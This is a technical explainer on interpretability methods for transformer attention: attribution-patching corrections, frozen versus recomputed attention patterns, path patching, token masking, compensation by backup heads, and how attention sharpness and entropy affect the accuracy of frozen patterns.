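These results are consistent with AtP*, because Zhang and Wang patch head outputs, MLP neurons, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but never queries or keys. A head's softmax runs before the head produces its output, and that output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so any error in the estimate must come from later layers. Those layers also contain softmaxes, but the Hessian combines their effect with that of normalisation and MLP layers, so it doesn't show how much of the error is due to attention.

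Their evidence against local explanations comes from MLP neurons. They compare the second derivative of the output with the second derivative of the neuron's activation function f, and find that the first is 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with the second. But if z is the neuron's input and a = f(z) its output, the chain rule gives

```
d²M/dz² = M′(a) · f″(z) + M″(a) · f′(z)²
```

The first term is the neuron's own curvature, f″, multiplied by M′(a), the neuron's effect on the output. Because M′(a) differs from neuron to neuron, the left-hand side could correlate weakly with f″ alone even if there were no downstream curvature.

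Another of their results suggests that the local function matters a great deal. In Pythia-410M, the median error is 35.2% when they patch neurons before the activation function, but 4.3% when they patch them after it. Setting a neuron's input to a new value has the same true effect as setting its output to the corresponding value, so the two cases differ only in whether the linear estimate includes the activation function. Most of the error for these neurons therefore seems to come from approximating that function as linear. Queries and keys also come just before a nonlinearity, the softmax, so the one AtP* addresses is likely to matter.

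For the saturated head at the start of this section, the methods give these estimates of the effect of lowering the score from 10 to 0:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Frozen pattern | 0 |
| Gradient | −0.00045 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.0027 |
| Gradient at temperature 2 | −0.066 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −0.451 |
| AtP* | −0.500 |
| True effect | −0.500 |

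A single second-order step fails because the softmax is so flat at the starting point that its second derivative is also tiny. The second-order term can still be used to detect unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide it by the first-order estimate and flag a component when the ratio exceeds about 0.3; here the ratio is 5. In their tests on Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

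Zhang and Wang also report that their correction beats AtP* on the heads of Pythia-410M, with an error of 1.0% against 2.9% for AtP*. This comparison barely tests the softmax correction, because the test patched head outputs, and the correction in its original form changes only the estimates for queries and keys. Zhang and Wang also wrote their own version of AtP*, and their description of it differs from the original.

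### Individual and joint effects

Zhang and Wang's results for GIM are mixed. In the same test on Pythia-410M, GIM lowers the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. But on the five most important heads, it is significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2 on the indirect object task, the error rises from 18% to 55%. Some loss of accuracy is expected, since GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several things together, while the test measures the effect of patching one head.

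Zhang and Wang also ran their five-step correction on six combinations from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that Edin and colleagues had used. The two papers' CPR scores for EAP-IG with interpolated inputs agree to within 0.1, so a comparison is reasonable:

| Model and task | EAP-IG | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | 1.63 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
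| Gemma-2 2B, indirect object | 3.20 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 1.16 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.64 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2 2B, easy science questions | 1.53 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

GIM matches or beats the five-step correction everywhere, although it is usually worse at estimating the effects of the most important heads. On CMD, the five-step correction beats EAP-IG in five of the six cases, while GIM only matches EAP-IG overall. The second-order correction and exact patching are therefore better choices for learning what one head does. GIM looks better for finding connections that together produce a right answer, but the evidence for it is weaker if the circuit has to match the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

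### Learning the errors from a sample

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) proposes Guided-AP, a method that corrects gradient estimates without trying to identify the source of their errors. It measures a small sample of components exactly, calculates the error of each gradient estimate in the sample, and adds the median error to the estimates of all the unmeasured components. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2 9B, this lowered the average error for MLP neurons by 17% to 26% compared with using all the exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

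The gains are greater when researchers study many prompts of the same kind, because the same components tend to have similar errors each time. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Zhang and colleagues measured the errors of attention heads on some factual prompts and used them to correct estimates of the heads' average effects on other factual prompts. This reduced the error in those averages by 75% to 79%, without exact measurements on the new prompts.

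On a single prompt, Guided-AP would probably still miss a saturated query or key. Its estimate is close to zero, so it isn't among the largest estimates, and the median error of the sample reflects typical components. Guided-AP would find it only if it happened to be in the sample, whereas AtP* recomputes the softmax for every query and key.

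## Freezing or recomputing patterns in patching and ablation experiments

Attribution patching and its corrections are meant to approximate exact activation patching, which itself has several versions. After a researcher changes one component, later heads can either recompute their attention patterns or keep the ones recorded before the change. These versions measure different causal effects, which can have opposite signs.

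### Three effects of one patch

Suppose patching an early component changes a later head's input at one token. If the head recomputes its pattern, the change in the output is the total effect. Freezing the pattern isolates the effect through the values, while restricting the patch to the head's queries or keys isolates the effect through the pattern.

In the running example, let the patch change the third token's value from −1 to 1 and its score from 0 to 2:

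| Run | Third weight | Third value | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.090 | −1 | 0.575 | |
| New value, frozen pattern | 0.090 | 1 | 0.755 | +0.180 |
| New key only | 0.422 | −1 | 0 | −0.575 |
| Both | 0.422 | 1 | 0.845 | +0.269 |

The two partial effects add up to −0.395, but the total effect is +0.269. The difference is the interaction. The patch moves attention to the third token, which would lower the output if that token's value were still −1, but the patch has also changed the value to 1.

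The effect of changing the value also depends on the attention pattern. The change raises the output by 0.180 under the old pattern and by 0.845 under the new one.

### Ordinary activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the standard procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
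2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the model run normally, and measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every activation of interest.

The model recomputes everything after the patch, so later heads form new queries, keys and values, and the experiment measures the total effect. Patching a head's output replaces the combined result of that head's pattern and values, so it cannot show which of the two mattered.

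The result also depends on the direction of the patch. What Heimersheim and Nanda call noising puts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to see whether the model loses the right answer. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the right answer returns. If the model needs both of two components, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either component is enough, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising only one does not break it.

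*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effects of denoising and noising a component differ by an interaction between that component and everything that bypasses it. The experiment used GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, with a corrupted prompt that contained three unrelated names. Denoising head 9 of layer 9 (written 9.9) raised the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 2.575, but noising the same head lowered it by only 0.294. The interaction, −2.281, nearly cancels the head's effect when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt.

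The interaction disappears if the rest of the model responds linearly to both changes. Freezing every later pattern therefore removes the part from the softmax, but leaves the part from MLP layers and normalisation. The interaction also shrinks when the two prompts are more alike. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads similarly, with a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

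### Path patching

An ordinary patch can't show whether one head affects another directly or through a third. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate these cases while studying indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The example sentence ends with "John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". To test whether an early head directly influences the query of a later one, the procedure is:

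1. Run the model on this sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again. Replace the early head's output with the one from the other sentence, and hold every other head's output at its original value. MLP layers and normalisation recompute.
3. Record the query that the later head would form in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only that query. Everything after it recomputes. Record the change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

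Step 2 of path patching freezes the other heads' whole outputs. This is stricter than freezing their patterns, because a head with a frozen pattern still passes on changes in its input. In step 4, the later head computes a new pattern from the new query, and all subsequent heads respond to the result.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) does not freeze the other components, so they respond to the early head's new output. The result therefore includes every route from that head to the later one, and the paper notes that this does not establish that the two communicate directly.

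### Queries, keys and values separately

The receiver in path patching can be a head's query, key or value, so researchers can separate effects on the head's attention pattern from effects on its values. Wang and colleagues first found three name mover heads, which attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name. They then patched into the queries of these heads and found four earlier heads that influence them. When they patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to "John". They called the four earlier heads S-inhibition heads because these heads reduce attention to the subject, "John".

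They then patched into the values of the S-inhibition heads and found heads that detect the repeated name. Some of these were induction heads, and patching into their keys revealed two heads that attend to the previous token. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 medium, found by patching into the name movers' queries and the inhibition heads' values.

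Freezing the patterns would have hidden much of this mechanism. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, then recomputed the rest of the model. The average logit difference changed from 3.55 to −3.16, and the name movers attended to "John" and copied it instead. With frozen patterns, the name movers would have kept attending to "Mary", so most of the reversal would probably have disappeared.

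Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). They conceptually copy each component once for every later component that reads from it, so a head's query can take its input from one text and its key from another. They used this to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model.

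According to that account, the value and query depend only on the token at their own position, and the key depends only on a head that reads the previous token. For each claim, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues replaced everything else that feeds the input in question with activations from a random text. They measured how much this changed the loss, compared with replacing all paths through the induction heads:

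| Input tested | Share explained | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| Query | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| Key | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 71.8% |

The three unexplained shares add up to 133.9%, almost twice the share for all three together. Part of the mismatch comes from the measure, which averages absolute changes in loss regardless of whether two errors cancel. Still, the numbers show that one cannot test the inputs separately and add up the results.

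The separate tests showed that the account was incomplete because first-layer heads also read from the token at their own position and write the result back there. Including those paths raised the explained share to 86.2% for the value and 72.6% for the query.

### Constrained patching of features

Ameisen and colleagues use a more restricted intervention to test attribution graphs. A feature in their cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so changing it means changing several MLP outputs:

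1. Choose a feature, a factor such as −1 to multiply its activation by, and a range of layers.
2. Calculate how the new activation would change each MLP output in that range, starting from the outputs recorded in an ordinary run.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these new values and run the model from the last layer in the range. Later MLP layers recompute, but all attention patterns stay as recorded.

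Adding the change to each layer as the model runs could count it twice, because the change in one layer may already cause part of the change in the next. Calculating all the outputs in advance avoids this, but also prevents changes in one layer from affecting later layers within the range. In the acronym example, if the range covers every layer with features for saying an acronym, suppressing "Analytics" cannot change those features. The measured effect on the answer therefore depends on where the range ends.

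An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range. It captures knock-on effects there, but errors build up because the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking individual edges.

| Procedure | Held fixed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Nothing after the patch | Everything after the patch |
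| The same with frozen patterns | Later attention patterns | Values, MLP layers and normalisation |
| Path patching | Outputs of other heads up to the receiver | MLP layers and normalisation up to the receiver, then everything |
| Patching one head's query or key | That head's values | Its pattern and everything later |
| Constrained patching | All patterns, and MLP outputs in the chosen range | MLP layers after the range |

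### A result that changes with the choice

Tanyel and Ayvaz patched 18,221 sites in six small language models and measured the effect of each patch with attention patterns recomputed and with them frozen. At each site, they copied either the whole residual stream vector from another prompt or only its component along one direction, which they had trained so that the patch made the model give the other prompt's answer. Freezing all later patterns preserved 90% of the summed effect of the whole-vector copies, but only 61% of the effect of the learned directions.

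One example changes two words in a positive movie review to make it negative. At the verb, in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole vector produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while copying the learned direction produced 86%. Freezing the attention patterns removed nearly all of this advantage. Copying the direction had worked mainly by making the last word of the prompt attend more to the verb, which copying the whole vector did not do to the same extent.

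Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the learned direction's advantage over the whole vector to the training objective, which rewards any change that produces the desired answer. A researcher who ran the experiment only with free patterns might conclude that the direction isolates the sentiment better. Freezing attention removed none of the advantage at the last word, because the model reads its answer from that position.

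The result also depends on which patterns the researcher freezes. Across all sites, the learned directions had a larger effect than whole-vector copies. Freezing every later pattern removed 58% of the summed excess, while freezing only the last position's attention removed 43%.

The 90% figure for whole-vector copies doesn't mean that pattern effects are usually small, because it is a sum over many sites and the effects can still be large at a few of them. The figure also applies to whole residual stream vectors, and patching an individual head can give a very different result, as it does for the S-inhibition heads.

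### Masking a token or zeroing its weight

Researchers who want to know what a head takes from one token face a similar choice. They can mask the token by setting its score to minus infinity, so that the softmax divides its weight among the other tokens. Or they can set its weight to zero after the softmax and leave the other weights alone. For the first token of the running example, this gives:

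| Intervention | Weights | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.575 | |
| Mask the score | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | −0.269 | −0.844 |
| Zero the weight | 0, 0.245, 0.090 | −0.090 | −0.665 |
| Set the score to 0 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 0 | −0.575 |

The last row describes a common mistake. Setting a token's score to 0 still leaves it some weight, as *AtMan* (2023) points out, and even increases its weight if the score was negative.

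If v_j is the token's value and v̄_rest is the average of the other values under the renormalised weights, the changes are

```
masking:   −A_j · (v_j − v̄_rest)
zeroing:   −A_j · v_j
```

Masking measures how the head's output changes when the token's attention goes to the other tokens instead. Zeroing freezes the original pattern and measures the token's contribution under it. If all three values were 10 higher, masking would still lower the output by 0.844, but zeroing would lower it by 7.3. Zeroing can therefore make a token look important because of a constant shared by all values, which the head would output wherever it attended.

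Masking has the opposite drawback, because it changes how much the head reads from every other token. *WISH* (2026), a method for explaining models that process images and text, masks image tokens to see how a head contributes to a word. The paper derives that masking multiplies every remaining weight by 1/(1 − A), where A is the total weight removed. The weights on text tokens grow too, so a change in the prediction can come from the added weight on text as well as from the missing part of the image.

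The same contrast appears in dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. According to *Not All Attention Is All You Need* (2021), transformers usually apply dropout to attention weights after the softmax. The paper studies the alternative of adding minus infinity to randomly chosen scores before the softmax.

Fesser and colleagues use both kinds of intervention on attention sinks. They replace the sink's value while preserving the pattern to test what information the sink carries. They also remove attention to the sink while leaving the values unchanged to test whether the head needs to attend there. Zeroing the sink's value in every row is the same as zeroing its weights.

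Masking a sink can drastically change a head's output. If the sink has a weight of 0.95, masking it multiplies all other weights by 20, so a head that was nearly idle starts copying information from ordinary tokens.

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares masking the beginning token with zeroing its value in a robot-control model that generates actions by gradually removing noise. Masking changed the final action less than zeroing did from all 15 starting states, but on average it caused a larger immediate change in the attention layer's output. The size of the local change was therefore a poor predictor of the effect on behaviour. The comparison of layer outputs excluded queries with almost all their attention on the beginning token, which were about half of the queries in layer 1.

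Neither method completely removes a token from the model's computation, because earlier layers may already have copied information about it to other positions, where the head can still read it.

### Compensation by later components

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they removed all three name mover heads, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had a large direct effect on the answer, and the researchers called eight of them backup name movers. They suspected that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts.

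*The Hydra Effect* (2023) shows that when one attention layer is removed from a language model, another can compensate, even if the model was trained without dropout. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation experiment usually still shows that the removed component matters but understates how much. Unlike self-repair inside one softmax, this compensation involves several components.

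Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation in several model families when they removed single heads on ordinary training text. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Part of it came from the final normalisation, which rescales the remaining output, and part from a few MLP neurons that normally erase some of the head's contribution but stop when the head is removed. Neither mechanism requires attention patterns to change, so freezing them would not prevent all compensation.

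In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed to edit fewer than half as many heads for the same effect when they froze the attention patterns of all the others. The frozen heads could still attend to "Sally" if they already did, but their attention couldn't change in response to the edit. This suggests that when the patterns were free to change, the changes tended to counteract the edit.

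Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that only some of the "backup" heads take over when the name movers are removed. Of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Head 10.2 did behave like a backup, with its effect growing from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 10.7, which normally works against the right answer, shifted more, from −1.25 to +0.27, so much of the apparent compensation may come from this head no longer opposing the right answer. Wang and colleagues replaced heads with their average outputs, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues used outputs from a single corrupted prompt, so their numbers need not match.

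Heads outside a circuit can reduce the logit difference when the circuit is missing. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing the other 118 lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was missing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation generally comes from such standing opposition. They studied how four chat models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They weakened and then reversed the signal in these neurons step by step, and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 against it and 16 with it, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on should stay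 flat until the signal falls below some level. Straight lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well.

They had chosen directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other components. In the indirect object task, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal.

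### A confound or part of the mechanism?

Whether freezing patterns improves an experiment depends on what the researcher wants to know. Kamath and colleagues wanted to test whether certain features make a chosen group of heads attend to "Sally". If other heads start attending to the name when the chosen ones stop, Haiku's answer stays the same and a correct explanation can look wrong. Freezing the other heads' patterns removes that confound. But if the researcher wants to know whether disabling the chosen heads would stop Haiku from repeating the name, freezing the other heads' patterns would hide their compensation and exaggerate the effect.

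Freezing the name movers' patterns would remove the mechanism of the S-inhibition heads, which work by changing where the name movers attend. The results of Ahmad and colleagues support a similar view of compensation. If a later component opposes an earlier one in every ordinary run, its response to the earlier one's ablation is normal behaviour.

The case for calling the response an artefact is stronger when the patch itself is unnatural. Tanyel and Ayvaz's learned directions could draw attention to a word when copying the whole vector from a real prompt did not. One check is to compare the patterns on two unpatched prompts. If a head's attention differs between them in the same way that the patch changes it, the change is probably part of how the model normally works.

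Frozen patterns can also be unnatural, because they can keep a head attending to a token after the patch has removed the reason for attending to it. In the example at the start of this section, the output of 0.755 combines one prompt's pattern with the other prompt's value, a combination that neither prompt produces. Running the experiment with both frozen and recomputed patterns is therefore worthwhile. The difference between the results is the effect of the pattern path plus its interaction with the values.

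### What a report of such an experiment must state

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that the choice of metric and of corrupted input can change which components seem important. The treatment of attention adds further choices. To let others reproduce the result, researchers need to state:

- **The prompts and the direction of the patch.** This includes which prompt the model runs on, which one supplies the new activation, and how the two differ.
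- **Where the change enters.** A patch to the residual stream can reach queries, keys and values, while a patch to a head's query can affect that head only through its pattern.
- **What stays fixed.** "Frozen attention" can mean frozen patterns or frozen head outputs. The report should name the layers, heads and positions, the run that supplied the recorded values, and whether normalisation and MLP layers recompute.
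- **The replacement.** A removed activation may become zero, an average over a named dataset, or its value on another prompt.
- **How a token was removed.** Masking its score, zeroing its weight and zeroing its value are different operations, and only masking makes the other weights grow.
- **The strength and range of a feature edit.** The report should give the factor that multiplies the activation and the range of layers, and say how the researchers chose them.
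- **The measure.** The report should say whether it averages signed or absolute changes, and whether the interaction counts towards the value path, the pattern path or neither.

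## Near-one-hot and diffuse heads: when a frozen pattern stays accurate

Running an experiment with both frozen and recomputed patterns shows how much freezing matters for that intervention. Researchers can often predict the result from how sharply a head attends and how far the intervention moves its scores. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, its pattern hardly changes until another token's score overtakes that one's, and then most of the weight moves at once. If a head divides its attention among several tokens, even a small change in scores shifts its weights, although the output may stay the same if the tokens have similar value vectors.

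### Measuring sharpness

The usual measure of how widely a row spreads its attention is Shannon entropy:

```
H = −Σ_j A_j · log A_j
```

The entropy H of an attention pattern is 0 when one token has all the weight and log n when n tokens share it equally. The effective number of tokens is exp(H), which is 5 when five tokens have a weight of 0.2 each.

The maximum entropy grows with the length of the text, as *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) points out, so raw entropies from texts of different lengths are hard to compare. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, log n, gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1.

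The margin is the highest score in the row minus the second highest. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the largest weight to the second largest.

| Row | Top weight | Effective number of tokens | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (scores 2, 1 and 0) | 0.665 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Two tokens with scores 5 and 0 | 0.993 | 1.04 | 5 |
| Two tied tokens, 998 others far below | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| One token 5 above 9,999 tied others | 0.015 | about 9,400 | 5 |

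Entropy measures how spread out the current weights are, while the margin measures how far the scores must move before another token takes the lead. In the last row both are high, so the leading token is safe from being overtaken even though it receives hardly any of the attention.

### A bound on how far the weights can move

Suppose an intervention changes the score of each token j by d_j, and no score moves by more than δ. The new weights are

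```
A′_j = A_j · exp(d_j) / Σ_k A_k · exp(d_k)
```

The denominator is a weighted average of the factors exp(d_k), so it lies between e^(−δ) and e^δ. The factor exp(d_j) lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

```
e^(−2δ) ≤ A′_j / A_j ≤ e^(2δ)
```

If δ is 0.1, no weight can grow by more than 22% or shrink by more than 18%, but if δ is 1, a weight can change by a factor of up to 7.4. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax weights, so only the differences between the d_j matter. For example, if every score rises by between 3.0 and 3.2, we can subtract 3.1 from each d_j and use δ = 0.1.

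The same argument works for groups of tokens. If we split the row into any two groups, the odds of attending to one group rather than the other change by a factor of at most e^(2δ). The most weight moves when the odds go from e^(−δ) to e^δ, so

```
weight moved between groups ≤ tanh(δ/2)
```

This is 0.05 for δ = 0.1 and 0.46 for δ = 1, however many tokens the row contains. If a quantity z depends linearly on the head's output, the error in z from freezing the pattern is at most tanh(δ/2) times the difference between the largest and smallest g_j. Here g_j is again the derivative of z with respect to token j's weight, calculated from the values after the intervention.

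The bound has to start from changes in the scores. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the change in a dot-product attention layer's output can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in its input. A score is a product of a query and a key, so the same change to a key changes the score more when the query is longer. Normalisation before the layer limits these lengths, but computing the scores with and without the intervention and comparing them is still simpler.

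### Switching and drifting

In a head that can attend to only two tokens, the top weight is σ(margin). The table shows what happens when only the first token's score changes:

| Margin before | Change in first score | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| 5 | −4 | 0.993 | 0.731 |
| 5 | −6 | 0.993 | 0.269 |
| 0 | +1 | 0.500 | 0.731 |

A frozen pattern keeps the weight in the third column. With a margin of 5, that weight is nearly right after a shift of −1 but badly wrong after a shift of −6. With a margin of 0, a shift of −1 changes the weight by 0.23, about twenty times as much as at a margin of 5.

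If no score moves by more than δ and the margin is greater than 2δ, the leading token is guaranteed to keep its lead. The gradient of a saturated head does not indicate whether another token will take the lead.

Interventions on real models can easily be large enough to move most of a head's attention off a token. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", one token's weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which corresponds to a drop of 4.3 in its score relative to the rest of the row.

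How much a switch or a drift changes the output depends on the tokens' values. If the two values are 1 and 0.9, the fall in weight from 0.993 to 0.269 changes the output by only 0.07. If they are 1 and −1, the smaller move from 0.5 to 0.731 changes it by 0.46.

A frozen pattern can be inaccurate even for a sharp head if the head attends to a sink. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.95 and a value of zero, so the head's whole output comes from the remaining 0.05. If the sink's score falls by 1, its weight drops to 0.875 and the other tokens' share rises to 0.125. The pattern still looks much the same, but the head's output is now 2.5 times as large, which the frozen pattern doesn't capture. The error is small in absolute terms for one head, but most heads in the largest Llama 3.1 models attend mainly to the first token, so such errors could add up.

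### When many tokens share the attention

A diffuse head is not equally sensitive to every kind of change. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive an upper limit on the largest singular value of the softmax Jacobian, which measures how strongly the weights can respond to a small change in the scores. If A₁ and A₂ are the two largest weights, the limit is

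```
A₁ · (1 − A₁ + A₂)
```

The formula gives its maximum value, 0.5, when two tokens have half the weight each. Its value is close to zero for a one-hot row and for a row that spreads its weight evenly over many tokens. For 1,000 tokens with equal weights, it gives 0.001, so the weights in such a row seem to barely change. In a large vision transformer, the formula came within 3.5% of the exact value on average.

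This measure adds up squared changes, so a thousand tiny changes give a small total even when they all push in the same direction. If half of the 1,000 scores rise by 1, no single weight changes by more than 0.0005, but the total weight on that half of the tokens rises from 0.5 to 0.731, just as in the two-token head.

What matters for the output is whether the score changes line up with the values. To first order, the change in z is

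```
Σ_j A_j · (g_j − ḡ) · d_j
```

This is the attention-weighted covariance between the score changes and the tokens' contributions. For example, 100 tokens might have equal weights, contributions with a standard deviation of 1, and score changes with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the score changes and contributions are unrelated, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the typical effect on z is about 0.05. If they are perfectly correlated, the effect is about 0.5.

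A frozen pattern approximates a broad head reasonably well when an intervention disturbs the head's scores at random, but poorly when the intervention shifts the head's attention toward one kind of token. Editing a query-side feature is likely to cause such a shift, because it changes the scores of all the keys that match that feature.

### Entropy in trained models

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, measured the normalised entropy of the last token's attention in two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.2 1B on 11 tasks. In all three models and on all the tasks, entropy averaged over the heads in each layer fell sharply in the first layers, rose and then declined through the middle ones, and rose again in the late layers before a final drop. The two Qwen3 models, which have the same number of layers and heads, also had very similar entropies head by head. The small models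 in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* show a simpler decline with depth, but the study covers only selected cases and warns against generalising from them.

Few heads were consistently sharp or diffuse. Of the 448 heads in Qwen3-0.6B, Chen and colleagues list three whose normalised entropy stayed below 0.06 on every task and four whose entropy stayed above 0.5. A head's effective number of tokens is the text's length raised to the power of its normalised entropy. Entropies of 0.06 and 0.5 therefore correspond to 1.3 and about nine tokens for the shortest prompts, which averaged 78 tokens, and to 1.6 and 61 tokens for the longest, which averaged 3,760.

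The three sharp heads mostly attended to sinks and nearby tokens. The four diffuse heads did not spread their attention evenly, but picked out relevant words from all over the prompt. Chen and colleagues then masked each group and measured the model's scores:

| Task | Unchanged model | Without the diffuse heads | Without the sharp heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| GSM8K | 32.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 |
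| MMLU | 50.5 | 18.0 | 46.0 |
| NarrativeQA | 13.7 | 11.0 | 14.2 |
| Finding a fact in a long text | 81.0 | 69.0 | 80.0 |

They conclude that high-entropy heads are hubs for reasoning. The location of these heads may explain part of the damage, since three of the four are in the first layer and none of the random comparison groups contained more than one first-layer head. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who freezes patterns, because the heads that are safest to freeze may contribute little, while some very important heads spread their attention and are exposed to drift.

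A head's sharpness also varies between prompts. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots entropy across queries and separates "rigid" heads, whose attention stays dense and steady, from "dynamic" ones. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) instead measures the trace of the softmax Jacobian, Σ A_j · (1 − A_j). The trace is 0 for a one-hot row and close to 1 for an even spread over many tokens. In the examples shown, one right and one wrong answer per dataset, it was higher when the model was wrong, especially in the middle layers. If this holds more widely, frozen patterns may be least reliable on the prompts where a researcher is trying to explain a model's mistake.

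### Circuit collapse

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, studied how easily a sharp head switches to the wrong token. Information that a head doesn't use still affects the normalisation before the attention layer, and so rescales the head's queries and keys. If this rescaling makes a sharp head attend to a different token, they call the result circuit collapse. For example, an induction head fails if the earlier head that should attend to the previous token attends to another token instead.

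Lengthening the query alone can't cause a switch, because it multiplies all scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Changes in the lengths of the keys can, and their effect depends on the overall size of the scores. Suppose that the leading token's key becomes 6% shorter and the other token's key 6% longer:

| Scores before | Scores after | Top token's weight before | Same token's weight after |
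|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 4.7 and 0 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| 50 and 45 | 47 and 47.7 | 0.993 | 0.332 |

Both rows start with a margin of 5 and identical weights, but only the second switches. A margin therefore protects against this kind of disturbance only if it is large compared with the scores, and an attention pattern doesn't show the scores.

Menary and colleagues added random noise to the lengths of the queries and keys in a small transformer trained on addition problems. They counted a row as sparse if one token had at least 95% of the weight. With noise of 11%, about 1% of sparse rows switched to another token. In two variants of the model, noise of 7.5% and 5.5% produced the same rate.

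When Menary and colleagues added noise of a few percent only to sparse rows, the model's accuracy hardly changed. The same noise in rows with a top weight below 70% lowered accuracy noticeably. This fits the prediction that sharp attention, unlike diffuse attention, resists small disturbances. But they point out that the less sharp rows may also be more common, or sit in earlier layers, where errors have more layers left to grow through. They also prove that changes in key length do not affect an evenly spread row, to first order, if those changes are unrelated to what the tokens contribute. This is the case of cancelling terms described above.

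The noise was artificial, and the experiment doesn't show how often collapse happens in ordinary use. In the same model, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the median, so natural variation in length is at most about as large as the noise. The 1% figure is mildly reassuring about small edits. It does not apply to patches that swap in a query or key from another prompt, because they can change the direction of the query or key as well as its length.

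### Why sharpness falls as texts get longer

Poorly matching tokens add up in the denominator, so the same margin gives the top token less weight in a longer text. The table assumes that all the other tokens are tied:

| Tokens in the row | Top weight at margin 5 | Margin needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 11.4 |

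To keep the same attention weight on its top token, a head must score that token above the others by about 2.3 more each time the text becomes ten times longer. A head that is sharp on a 20-token prompt, and therefore safe to freeze there, may be diffuse in a long document.

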